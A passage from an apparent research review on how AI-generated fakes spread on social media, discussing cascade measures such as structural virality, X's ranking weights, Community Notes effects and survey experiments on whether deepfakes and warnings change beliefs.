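The averages of 2 to 3 million impressions therefore describe prominent fakes, and most AI fakes presumably reach far fewer people. The bias toward prominent posts affects both AI and other fakes, so it distorts the comparison between them only if popularity influences flagging more for one group than for the other.

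Comparing only flagged posts can make AI fakes appear to reach more people than ordinary fakes when both are equally popular. Suppose that in each group, 900 of every 1,000 posts get 10,000 views and 100 get a million. Note writers flag half of the popular posts in both groups, but they flag one in ten of the small ordinary fakes and only one in 50 of the small AI fakes, because a convincing AI image takes longer to arouse suspicion. The flagged ordinary fakes then average about 364,000 views and the flagged AI fakes about 738,000, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that AI doubles a fake's audience.

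Some evidence suggests that note writers treat AI and miscaptioned posts differently. In CONVEX, AI images received their first note after a median of 11.7 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for miscaptioned images, which is consistent with AI fakes taking longer to attract objections. If public notes reduce later engagement, this delay would also give AI posts more time to collect likes. However, raters found notes on AI videos helpful more often than notes on miscaptioned videos (81% against 71%). This makes AI videos, perhaps including ones with little engagement, more likely to enter a dataset that requires helpful notes. *Request a Note* (2025) found that, among posts for which users had requested a note, those about entertainment or with media attached were more likely to get one. Both features are more common in AI fakes. These effects could make the measured gap too large or too small.

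Some AI fakes were probably also placed in the comparison group. Drolsbach and colleagues identified AI fakes from the text of the notes, but in CONVEX about 40% of the notes on AI-generated images did not mention AI explicitly. Gemma 3 may have inferred AI generation from some notes like these, but any fakes it missed would have been counted in the comparison group, which would tend to make a real difference between the groups look smaller.

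Studies also lose data when posts disappear. Chrysidis and colleagues excluded posts that users had deleted or X had made inaccessible, and Postiglione and colleagues lost 104 of their 414 items at various stages because the posts were gone. Drolsbach and colleagues collected their engagement figures after the notes were written, so they probably lost some posts too. Losses can be large even over a few months. In August, 11.5% of the posts in Wack and Warren's original sample from early 2026 were no longer available.

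Platforms are more likely to remove fakes that break their rules, such as sexual images or scams, and posts that thousands of users have reported. If the removed posts were often both harmful and popular, harm would look less closely related to views among the remaining posts than it really was. Moderation could therefore partly explain the finding that harmful posts get slightly fewer impressions.

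Finally, all three studies lack harmless AI content. Notes and fact-checks concern misleading posts, so a satirical picture that nobody disputes is usually absent. Such material is common. *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) classified about 12% of the images in a large collection of posts about the 2024 US election as AI-generated. Without comparing these images with flagged ones, researchers can't tell whether AI fakes get high engagement because they are fakes or because people like AI images.

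Studies that cover unflagged content give conflicting results. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) compares posts by the same LinkedIn users, which removes most differences in audience size, and reports more comments and reactions on posts with AI-written or AI-edited text. *The Meme Is the Message* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses 239,526 Instagram images about the US election and, after accounting for follower numbers, reports fewer likes and comments on the AI-generated ones. However, AI-generated memes did better than the separate effects of AI generation and the meme format would predict.

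In *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025) used software to label 5,660 posts from five Reddit communities. Posts with AI images averaged 1,809 upvotes when the software did not class them as misinformation and 22,991 when it did. Misinformation without AI images averaged 35,567. The labels are rough, since the misinformation classifier agreed with human reviewers on only about 80% of the titles they checked. Still, AI images went with less engagement in this sample, even among posts labelled misinformation, so the extra engagement on X may depend on the platform or on which fakes its users flag.

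## What reshare cascades show, and whether they predict harm

A repost total doesn't show how a post spread. Five thousand reposts might come from one celebrity's followers in an afternoon, or from strangers passing on a rumour for two weeks. To distinguish such cases, researchers reconstruct the cascade of reposts and measure its shape. If fakes spread in a recognisable shape, platforms could treat it as a warning sign.

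### Measuring a cascade

The *size* of a cascade is the number of people who posted or reshared the item. Its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest chain of reshares, and its *maximum breadth* is the largest number of people at any one depth. *Speed* is the time a cascade takes to reach a given size or depth. All four measures are based only on people who posted or reshared the item, so they leave out someone who watches a deepfake, believes it and tells a neighbour about it without resharing it.

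Depth can give a false impression, because one long chain is enough to make a cascade deep. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, therefore proposed structural virality, the average distance between all pairs of posts. The distance between two posts is the number of reshare links on the shortest path between them. For a cascade of n posts, the formula is:

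ν = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ / (n(n − 1))

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between post i and post j. The double sum and n(n − 1) both count every pair twice, once in each direction.

A post with 100 reshares forms a tree of 101 posts, or 5,050 pairs. If everyone reshares the original directly, the original is one step from each reshare, and any two reshares are two steps apart. The distances add up to 100 × 1 + 4,950 × 2 = 10,000, so the average distance between two posts is about 1.98. If each person instead reshares the previous post, the tree is a single line with distances from 1 to 100, which add up to 171,700 and average 34.

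| How 100 reshares happen | Depth | Maximum breadth | Structural virality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 people reshare the original | 1 | 100 | 1.98 |
| 90 reshare the original, and the other ten form one chain from it | 10 | 91 | 2.81 |
| Ten reshare the original, and nine more reshare each of those | 2 | 90 | 3.58 |
| Each person reshares the post before | 100 | 1 | 34 |

The cascade with the ten-step chain is five times as deep as the two-generation one, but its structural virality is lower because 91 of its 100 reshares came directly from the original. Structural virality can also mislead. Goel and colleagues point out that two large broadcasts joined by a long chain would score high, although few people would call that viral.

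Researchers need to know who reshared from whom to calculate any of this except size and some kinds of speed, and platforms rarely provide that information. Facebook and Instagram give only total cascade sizes, according to *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024). X's data link a repost to the original post but omit the reposter through whom the user found it, so researchers have to infer the links. Goel and colleagues picked whichever of the accounts a user followed had posted the same item most recently. They checked this rule against posts in which users credited someone by name, and estimate that it identifies the right person about 95% of the time.

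### Most large cascades are broadcasts

Goel and colleagues collected all tweets from July 2011 to June 2012 that linked to any of several dozen popular sites for news, videos, pictures and petitions. This gave them about a billion cascades, which averaged 1.3 posts. Only one in 4,000 reached 100 posts, and they studied the shapes of those 219,855.

The shapes ranged from pure broadcasts to long branching trees, but size was a poor predictor of shape. For pictures and videos, the correlation between size and structural virality was essentially zero. Even among cascades with 10,000 or more reposts, the median structural virality was below 3, close to the value of about 2 for a pure broadcast. The median for petitions was between 7 and 8, while the median for news stories rose from about 3 at 100 posts to just under 8 at 3,000. Goel and colleagues conclude that popularity depends mostly on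 the size of the largest broadcast, meaning the most people who reshared from any one account.

Synthetic media consist largely of pictures and videos, so if this pattern still holds, the best explanation for a fake's popularity will often be that one or two large accounts posted it. In the Carney case, a single commentator's retelling drew almost 4 million views. In a sample of cascades that Goel and colleagues plotted, the least and most structurally viral had almost identical growth curves, so a journalist also cannot infer from a fast-rising count that ordinary users are passing the fake from friend to friend.

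These data predate X's current ranking system, but a newer sample also shows a large role for broadcasts. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, reconstructed cascades for posts on X from 2023. They estimate that posts that received a public note would have averaged 2,234 reposts without it, about 1,571 of them at the cascade's broadest level. That level is usually the first, so around 70% of these reposts would have come more or less directly from the original author. The average structural virality was 6.2, so there were also long chains of reposts.

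### The dispute over true and false news

The best-known finding about cascades comes from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018). The researchers started with claims that six fact-checking organisations had rated, searched Twitter for replies that linked to those organisations' websites, and collected the tweets that people were replying to, with all their retweets. This gave them about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving about 3 million people.

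False claims spread more than true ones on every measure. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. Reach here counts only people who retweeted, so the audiences must have been much larger. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people and 20 times as long to reach a depth of ten. The gap was widest for political news. Vosoughi and colleagues also estimated that users were 70% more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one, after allowing for the original author's followers, activity, account age and verification.

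Automated accounts did not explain the gap. The researchers removed suspected bots before the main analysis, and when they put them back, true and false claims sped up by about the same amount. Selection bias was a more serious worry, because fact-checkers choose which claims to check. To test for it, three students rated 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had covered, and the differences between true and false claims were nearly identical to those in the main analysis.

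However, the second sample also consisted of rumours, which an algorithm had picked out. Ordinary news reports that nobody doubted are mostly missing from both samples, so the study compares false rumours with true ones and does not establish that falsehoods spread more than journalism. An earlier study of about 4,000 Facebook rumours by Adrien Friggeri and colleagues found little difference in cascade depth, and more shares for true rumours than for false ones. Vosoughi and colleagues mention it in a note, but discount it because it was smaller and covered a period before false news took off.

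Juul and Ugander (2021) raised a different objection in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*. Large cascades are almost always deeper and broader than small ones, so if a larger share of false cascades are large, false cascades will be deeper and broader on average, even if they spread no differently in other ways. Suppose every small cascade has a depth of 1 and every large one a depth of 8, whether the claim is true or false. If 10% of true cascades and 30% of false ones are large, the average depth is 1.7 for true cascades and 3.1 for false ones.

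To remove this effect, Juul and Ugander matched true cascades in Vosoughi and colleagues' data with randomly chosen false cascades of the same size, leaving out any cascade without a match. After matching, the two groups barely differed in depth, maximum breadth, structural virality or the time taken to reach a given number of users. In the invented example, matching by size would give both groups an average depth of 1.7.

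When they did the same with Goel and colleagues' data, cascades of petitions, videos, pictures and news stories still had different shapes at equal sizes. The method can therefore detect a difference in how things spread when there is one.

In the slides *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul explains why cascades of equal size might look alike. In a simple model of contagion, people who have a story can pass it on until they lose interest. A cascade of four people always has three shares and four losses of interest. A more infectious story is more likely to produce large cascades. But among cascades of the same size, infectiousness does not affect the order of these events or who passes the story to whom, which together determine the cascade's shape. The Twitter data are consistent with false and true rumours spreading by the same mechanism, with false ones more infectious.

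Much of the original finding still holds. False rumours did reach more people, and users were more likely to pass them on. The matching shows only that depth, breadth and speed add little once size is known. It also doesn't cover the very largest false cascades, which are the most likely to make the news, because true rumours rarely passed 1,000 retweeters and so few were available to match with them.

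If false news spread through unusually long chains, a platform could target it by attaching warnings to posts that had travelled far from their authors. In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander says such warnings would slow true and false news equally, as would restraining accounts with many followers. He favours measures that make people less likely to share falsehoods in particular, such as prompting them to think about accuracy before sharing.

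Other studies suggest that the shape of a cascade may sometimes help distinguish false rumours from true ones. In *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media*, Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022) analysed 126,301 rumour cascades from Twitter and found that resharing declined with depth, but less for false rumours than for true ones. They attribute this to herding, in which people copy those who shared before them. They controlled for differences between users and between cascades but did not compare cascades of equal size, so part of the effect may have the same source as the differences that disappeared when Juul and Ugander made that comparison.

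*Conspiracy vs science* (2020) compares Reddit discussions with the same number of posts, and those about conspiracy theories were more structurally viral than those about science. More than 24% of the conspiracy discussions grew beyond ten posts, compared with under 9% of the science ones, but science discussions were over seven times as likely to pass 1,000 posts. These are discussion trees rather than reshare cascades, though, and a long chain may just be two people arguing. The categories also describe subject matter, so a post in either could be true or false.

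None of these datasets separates out AI-generated material, which barely existed when users posted most of the content. Comparing AI fakes with matched fakes made without AI would show whether synthetic media spread by a different mechanism or are only more or less infectious.

### AI-generated images on Reddit

The December 2025 paper by Chauhan and colleagues does look at AI images, from five Reddit communities, and reports that it can predict almost perfectly which ones will spread. Its best model has an AUC of 0.998, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen viral cascade above a randomly chosen non-viral one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the result held for new posts, moderators could know in advance which fakes to worry about.

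The model's accuracy would not hold for predicting spread in advance, because the model uses information from after the spread. Chauhan and colleagues grouped their posts into 1,804 cascades, mostly by matching image addresses or following crosspost links. The strongest predictors were the numbers of posts in a cascade that their software had labelled as AI-generated and as misinformation. Nobody can count these until the posts exist, and a cascade with 20 flagged posts must have at least 20 posts. Even the version that used only text and image features, which had an AUC of 0.957, averaged those features over every post in the finished cascade. Cascades that combined AI images with misinformation lasted 13,848 hours on average, or about 19 months, so some of this information could have arrived more than a year after the first post.

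The outcome the model predicts is also questionable. Reddit has no follower network to show who copied whom, so when a post had no explicit crosspost link, Chauhan and colleagues connected it to whichever post in the group came just before it. If 27 people independently found a picture elsewhere and posted it, the method would record a single chain with 26 links. In all four categories of image, the reported average depth is exactly one less than the average size (25.96 and 26.96 for AI misinformation, for example), as it would be if every cascade were a single line. The high structural virality of AI misinformation, 7.14 against 0.56 for misinformation without AI images, may therefore measure little more than how many times people posted the pictures.

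The paper's prediction for individual posts is more believable. The model used only a post's text and image, which a moderator would have at the moment of posting, to predict whether the post would be in the top 20% for engagement relative to its age. Its AUC was 0.83 and its accuracy was 87%, compared with 80% accuracy for a model that always predicted "no".

A fair test of cascade prediction would give the model only the information available by a fixed time, such as six hours after the first post, and score it on cascades from a later period than its training data.

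### Ranking and notes

Reshare trees show how posts pass from person to person, but on X an algorithm decides much of what people see. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) studied the ranking code that X published in 2023. For each request, the system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user did not follow. It predicted how likely the user was to take each of several actions on each post, multiplied each probability by a weight, and added up the results. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5.

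The system adds the terms together, so a high chance of a like can make up for a low chance of a reply. Suppose a striking AI image has a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a retweet and a 0.1% chance of a reply. With weights of 0.5, 1 and 13.5, it scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.0135 = 0.0835 on these three terms. A post that starts a conversation, with chances of 2%, 0.5% and 0.5%, scores 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.0675 = 0.0825 and ranks just below it. In August 2026 X published new weights, in which a reply counts for 5 instead of 13.5. If the other two weights had stayed the same, the image would score 0.075 and the conversation 0.04.

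Li and Gao call likes and retweets instant reactions and treat replies and quotes as more thoughtful. In their 40 million tweets about the 2024 US election, replies made up 33% of the engagement with posts that linked to low-credibility sites and 46% for high-credibility sites, among posts with the same total engagement. They simulated X's ranking with other scoring rules. Changing the weights did little to shift exposure away from low-credibility posts and sometimes made things worse. Holding a post back until the system predicted enough replies and quotes did shift exposure away from low-credibility posts, without reducing total engagement.

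This mechanism fits the finding by Chrysidis and colleagues that AI-generated posts draw many likes relative to reposts and replies. Under an additive score, those likes could get the posts more distribution. But Li and Gao did not test AI content. They judged posts by the news sites linked in them, so they could label only 2.2% of tweets, and a deepfake video uploaded without a link would get no label. The distinction between instant and thoughtful engagement is also rough, since many replies are insults.

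The paper's title also implies more than its data show. Among the 18,884 labelled original posts that Li and Gao checked, low-credibility posts averaged about a third as many impressions as high-credibility ones. They claim that X's scoring rule gives low-credibility posts more exposure than another rule would, which could be true even if those posts are less popular overall.

Algorithmic ranking also makes cascades harder to reconstruct. When a user reposts a stranger's post that the feed recommended, it may be that no account they follow has shared it, so a method based on follower lists cannot reliably place them in the tree. Results from 2012 or 2017 may therefore describe a kind of spread that is now less common.

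Corrections also affect spread, and Slaughter and colleagues estimated by how much. They tracked 40,078 posts for which someone proposed a Community Note between March and June 2023. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. For each of these, they built a *synthetic control*, an average of posts without a displayed note, weighted to closely match the post's views, likes, replies, reposts and cascade shape until its note appeared. They estimated the note's effect by comparing the post with its control over the next 48 hours.

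| Measure | Change in growth after the note | Change in total, including before the note |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

Notes reduced further likes more than three times as much as further views. An analyst who used likes or reposts to estimate the exposure a note prevented would therefore greatly overestimate it. The average noted post still had 2.73 million views, compared with an estimated 2.89 million without the note. Based on the two percentages for views, about 1.7 million of the actual views came before the note appeared.

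Belief may not have fallen as much as likes and reposts did. Slaughter and colleagues warn that some users may still agree with a post but no longer want to say so publicly, and that seeing a false claim can make people more likely to accept it later, even if they doubted it at first. Many later viewers presumably also saw the note attached to the post, but the study has no data on what they concluded.

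Reductions were larger for posts that note writers had marked as containing altered media, though Slaughter and colleagues present this only as an association. They also found that, after a note, cascades were shallower and less structurally viral than others that had grown by the same amount. One explanation is that people far from the original author, who may not share the author's views, take more notice of the correction than the author's followers do. So shape can reflect how people respond to a post, even though true and false rumours of equal size have similarly shaped cascades.

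### Which of these studies measure harm

None of the cascade studies measures harm. Goel and colleagues, Juul and Ugander, and Chauhan and colleagues study the size and shape of cascades, Slaughter and colleagues study engagement and spread, and Li and Gao study how much exposure posts from different kinds of source get. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, simulate changes to a platform's feed or its users' habits, and measure the number of retweets, how widely users spread their attention, and how far audiences divide into separate groups.

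Vosoughi and colleagues come closest to linking cascades to harm, but they still fall well short. They open with a false tweet that Barack Obama had been injured in an explosion, after which the stock market lost $130 billion in value, but their own data do not include losses. They did analyse the words in replies, and found more surprise and disgust in replies to false rumours and more sadness, joy and trust in replies to true ones. These results describe only people who chose to reply, and a disgusted reader might have believed the rumour or seen through it.

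Cascade size could still predict harm if larger cascades tended to do more harm, but this assumption needs testing. The nearest evidence uses harm ratings from people or a language model, and the studies of X disagree about whether harmful posts get more or fewer reposts. Experiments can test how reshares affect beliefs, and one removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds.

Research on offline violence needs a different design because the outcome data must come from outside the platform. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2021) studied attacks on refugees in Germany. They measured weekly anti-refugee sentiment using posts on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland. When it rose, attacks increased more in municipalities where people used Facebook heavily than in similar places where they used it less. News events could have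 caused both the posts and the attacks, so they also examined Facebook and local internet outages, which had causes unrelated to refugees. The link between posts and attacks weakened during the outages.

This study measures real harm, but it measures spread by the general volume of hostile posts, most of which were presumably opinion. It cannot attribute an attack to any one post, and it has no data on cascades. To apply the design to a deepfake, researchers would need to know where and when people saw it, have local records of the harm it might cause, and find an accident, such as an outage, that kept some people from seeing it. A single fake would rarely cause enough incidents for the comparison to detect.

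### Early warning and damage

Cascades are more useful for early warning, where they can help decide which posts to check first. Early corrections prevent far more reposts than late ones. Slaughter and colleagues estimate that notes displayed within about 12 hours of posting prevented 24.9% of the reposts a post would have had, compared with 0.1% for notes that took longer than 47 hours. Corrections may remain useful for longer with some rumours. In *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*, cascades of false rumours lasted about 150 hours on average, twice as long as those of true rumours, although a single late retweet can greatly extend a cascade's lifetime.

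Goel and colleagues' results suggest that a post from a large account would be a good signal that an item will spread widely, and this signal is visible immediately. But large cascades are so rare that even an accurate system would raise many false alarms. At their rate of one cascade in 4,000 reaching 100 posts, a million new posts would include about 250 that reach that size. A system that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would raise about 225 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. Reviewers would also have to judge which of the 225 could hurt anyone, because neither early speed nor account size shows that.

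For measuring damage after the event, the size of a cascade is a poor substitute for records of what happened to people. The Fideuram fraud had no cascade because nobody reshared the phone call. When there is a cascade, its timestamps may be its most useful feature. If a man attacks a shop after a fake video accuses its owner of a crime, an investigator can check whether any account he followed had shared the video before he set out. An earlier share would show that he could have seen the video, which is necessary but not sufficient for blaming it. If every share came after the attack, and he had no other way to see the video, it could not have been the cause.

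## Experiments on whether fakes change beliefs

A cascade can show that someone could have seen a fake before acting, but not whether the fake changed that person's mind. Researchers usually study this with a *survey experiment*. They recruit people online, randomly choose some to see the fake, show the others something else or nothing, and then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the fake is the likely cause.

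### A worked example

In *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (2020), Dobber, Metoui and colleagues made a deepfake of a five-second television clip in which a leading politician from the CDA, the Dutch Christian Democrats, seemed to joke, "as Christ would say: don't crucify me for it". In October 2019 they showed the deepfake to 144 Dutch adults and the original clip to a control group of 133 others. Everyone then rated the politician from 1 to 7 on nine qualities, such as honesty and competence.

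The average rating was 4.31 after the deepfake and 4.62 after the original, a drop of 0.31 points. To compare results across different scales, researchers divide such a difference by the *standard deviation*, which measures how widely individual answers vary. Here it was about 1.03 points, so the effect was 0.30 standard deviations, which is fairly small. The margin of error depends on the number of people:

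1.96 × 1.03 × √(1/144 + 1/133) ≈ 0.24

The data are therefore compatible with a true drop of about 0.07 to 0.55 points. Ratings of the politician's party also fell, from 4.76 to 4.46 on a scale from 0 to 10, but this difference was not statistically significant. The same calculation gives a range from a drop of 0.85 to a rise of 0.25, so the experiment was too small to establish whether the party was harmed.

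Dobber and colleagues expected the joke to hurt the politician most among Christians, who made up about half the sample, but the drop was larger among the non-religious. There was a bigger drop among very religious people who had voted for the CDA, but only 14 of them saw the fake and 10 the original. The averages for all CDA voters imply that the less religious among them liked him better after the fake than after the original (about 5.0 against 4.6), which looks more like noise than a real reaction.

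### Four outcomes

Experiments on fakes can measure four outcomes: whether viewers take the item for genuine, whether they believe its claim, whether their attitude to someone changes, and whether they act differently. One outcome does not always predict another. Someone could recognise the Carney video as AI-generated and still believe that Canada planned to phase out older cars, because a commentator had said so. Someone else could believe the claim, welcome the plan and think better of Carney.

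Even a question about one outcome can measure a different one. In the Dutch experiment, 84 people rated the deepfake low on authenticity or credibility, but only 12 of them said they did so because the video looked manipulated. Many of the others gave low ratings because they did not trust politicians.

Dobber and colleagues cite an experiment on belief by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, also published in 2020. It used a 2018 BuzzFeed video in which a synthetic Barack Obama, voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele, called Donald Trump a crude name before Peele revealed that the video was fake. Vaccari and Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain one of three versions, then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

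| Version | Yes | Don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Four seconds, insult only | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26 seconds, no reveal | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Full video with the reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% |

Removing the reveal did not make people more likely to believe Obama had made the insult, but it did make them less sure. Since 17% said yes even after Peele had explained the trick, some of the yes answers probably reflect guesses about what Obama says in private. The experiment also had no group that saw no video, so it can't show how many people would have been unsure without watching one.

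Vaccari and Chadwick conclude that such uncertainty reduces trust in news on social media. The effect is tiny. The deceptive clips made people 8.5 percentage points more likely to be uncertain, and uncertain people scored 0.175 points lower on a four-point trust scale, so the clips lowered average trust by about 0.015 points through uncertainty. The link between uncertainty and lower trust is only a correlation, because the researchers assigned the clips at random but not the uncertainty. Many such clips might add up to a larger loss of trust, but this experiment did not test that.

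### The same lie in text, sound and video

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025), Barari, Lucas and Munger worked with a professional actor and industry partners to make new deepfakes, and compared them with the same false stories in text and audio. They ran the experiments in autumn 2020, with 5,724 Americans according to *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?*, a blog post about the research.

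The fake videos convinced over 40% of people that a scandal had happened, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Text and audio convinced about as many, so the use of video does not explain that percentage. Nieman Lab, which reports on journalism, noted that audio had the largest average effect of the three. The videos made people think worse of the politician, but so did the other formats and ordinary negative campaign advertisements.

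Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, repeated the comparison with political deepfakes that a first-year student made quickly using easily available online tools. They tested the fakes on 443 people. The targets included Simon Harris, Ireland's deputy prime minister, and the opposition leader Mary Lou McDonald, according to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*. Each participant read a fabricated story between two true ones and said whether they remembered the event.

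The deepfakes led some people to "remember" scandals that never happened. In some cases they also reduced people's stated intention to vote for the politician, and the largest reduction was 20%. They were not consistently more effective than plain text. *Face/Off*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that people falsely remembered invented remakes of popular films as readily from a written description as from a deepfake clip.

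*Face/Off* also describes an older experiment in which researchers tried to convince people they had ridden in a hot-air balloon as children. A misleading text produced false memories in 80% of participants, and a doctored photograph did so in 50%. One possible reason is that a picture supplies the details, while a reader has to imagine them and may then mistake the imagined scene for a memory.

If these results hold for better fakes, AI may matter more because it makes convincing material cheap to produce than because video persuades better than text. But the experiments showed the item to every participant, so they couldn't detect any advantage video gains by attracting more attention. On a social media feed, a video might persuade more people than a headline just because more people stop to watch it.

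### Seeing through a fake

Many studies measure only whether people can spot a fake, and the results vary with the clips. Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, describes a British experiment in which 21.6% of participants picked out the one deepfake among five videos, when guessing would give 20%. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (Arisoy, Huq and colleagues, 2026), people who watched silent clips of celebrities accepted only 26.68% of the manipulated ones as authentic. The figure rose to 31.94% for familiar faces.

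Detection scores don't show whether a fake persuades people. Michael Hameleers and colleagues recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands and surveyed them three times within a week in 2021. Their experiment, which Petrova (2026) describes in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, used fake videos of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters and of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch politician, attacking immigrants. Participants rated both videos far less believable than genuine speeches, yet still thought worse of the politicians.

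The damage was worst among people who had supported the politician, perhaps because opponents' ratings had little room to fall. In Dobber and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, CDA voters as a whole barely changed their ratings. Hameleers and colleagues found no shift in broader political views, so Pelosi's apparent sympathy for the riot did not make Americans view it more favourably. In the United States, seeing the video twice increased the damage but did not make the video more believable. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week.

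The fakes of 2021 contained visual glitches and used voice actors, but flawed fakes can still convey information. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) had 365 Americans watch an accurate seven-minute lesson about viruses, either as filmed or with a synthetic face, voice or both. Viewers found the synthetic versions less credible but learned about as much from them as from the original. It is unclear whether the same would hold for a false lesson on a subject that viewers know well.

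### What warnings do

Labelling fakes will not remove all of their effect if people can disbelieve a video and still react to it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this with fake confession videos. In their second experiment, in April 2023, 275 Americans watched a one-minute video in which John Carter, a fictional local official, seemed to admit taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a version with another man's face swapped in. For the control group, slot machine noise drowned out the admission.

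Before watching the video, some participants read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that this video had been flagged as a deepfake. Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty and whether the video was a deepfake, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The last column shows the share who judged him guilty and gave the video's content as a reason.

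| Video and warning | Guilt | Video is a deepfake | Guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake, no warning | 2.14 | 0.27 | 86.5% |
| Fake, general warning | 0.73 | 0.18 | 62.5% |
| Fake, specific warning | 0.62 | 1.88 | 47.1% |
| Real, no warning | 2.18 | 0.33 | 89.7% |
| Real, general warning | 1.49 | −0.18 | 82.1% |
| Real, specific warning | 1.29 | 0.97 | 65.8% |
| Control | −0.29 | 0.00 | 10.4% |

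Without a warning, the fake confession was as damaging as the real one. It raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control group, and the specific warning removed 1.52 of those points, or about 63%. The remaining effect was 0.60 standard deviations, but each group had only 34 to 48 people, so the true figure could plausibly be between 0.14 and 1.05.

The general warning lowered guilt ratings almost as much as the specific one, although it did not make people more likely to think the video was fake. It also lowered guilt ratings for the real confession. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings, which seem to make people doubt all video. The specific warning weakened the real confession too. When the researchers falsely labelled a genuine recording as a deepfake, the share who judged Carter guilty because of it fell from 90% to 66%, which is a direct measurement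 of the liar's dividend.

Their most striking result is that some people who said they knew the video was fake still relied on it. In the first experiment, with 175 Americans, 52 of the 75 people who saw the fake with a specific warning agreed that it was a deepfake. Those 52 gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, against −0.40 in the control group, and 28 of them relied on the video's content to judge Carter guilty.

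This result is weaker than the main comparison because the 52 selected themselves by their answers, so they may differ from the control group in other ways. Carter and the scandal are also fictional. Participants had no other information about him, and some may have treated the confession as part of the story the researchers wanted them to accept. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they can't rule this out, though nothing in participants' written explanations suggested confusion about it.

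Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. They used Synthesia, a commercial AI video tool, to create a witness who said on a podcast that she had seen a local politician drive away from a hit-and-run crash. Participants who received a deepfake warning gave lower guilt ratings than those who didn't, but higher ratings than people who had only read a summary of the crash. When a voiceover also described the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions, the video's effect was still about half as large as that of an unwarned video of a respected doctor.

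The summary offered no other suspect, and Spearing and colleagues suggest that people kept the accusation because rejecting it left the crash unexplained. A real politician with a known record and an alibi might be easier to clear. This paper extends Clark and Lewandowsky's result to a new scenario and a larger sample, but it is not an independent replication because they also co-authored it.

Corrections can also reduce belief in a fake without undoing its other effects. In Hameleers and colleagues' experiment, a fact-check shown straight after the fake made people less likely to believe it but did not repair the politician's reputation. Marquart found a similar pattern for false accusations in an experiment with 788 people in its second wave. Calling an authentic video disinformation made it seem less credible for at least three days but did not change people's policy preferences. *AI labeling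 reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that, in Britain, an AI label on a text lowered its perceived accuracy but had limited other effects.

### How old the fakes are

Some recently published experiments tested older fakes. Hameleers and colleagues published in 2026 but tested videos from 2021. Wegmann and colleagues also published in 2026, but they made their fakes in 2023 by pasting a small animated face, 256 pixels square, into existing footage. The newest material in these experiments is the AI-generated video in Clark and Lewandowsky's third experiment, from September 2024, and Spearing and colleagues' Synthesia clips. Both show one person talking to a camera. Current video models can also produce whole scenes with sound, such as a riot or a crash, and the results may not carry over to those.

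Better fakes should be harder to spot, but it is less clear that they would change attitudes more. Clark and Lewandowsky's face swap already worked as well as a real recording when viewers had no warning, so a more realistic version could hardly have done better. The damage in Hameleers and colleagues' experiment did not depend on people believing the video. Improvements may matter most when viewers are suspicious and look for flaws, which is also when the older experiments are least useful.

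Spearing and colleagues gave their witness either a British or an Indian accent and expected British participants to trust the Indian accent less. Instead, the Indian-accented video produced higher guilt ratings, and fewer people suspected it was fake. One explanation is that listeners notice the flaws of synthetic speech more easily in an accent they know well.

### Removing reshares from Facebook

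All the experiments described so far used a survey in place of a real feed. Andrew Guess and colleagues, a group of academics and Meta researchers, changed real feeds during the 2020 US election. They chose consenting Facebook users at random and removed all reshared posts from their feeds for three months, while a control group kept its normal feed. The researchers tracked both groups through surveys and platform records.

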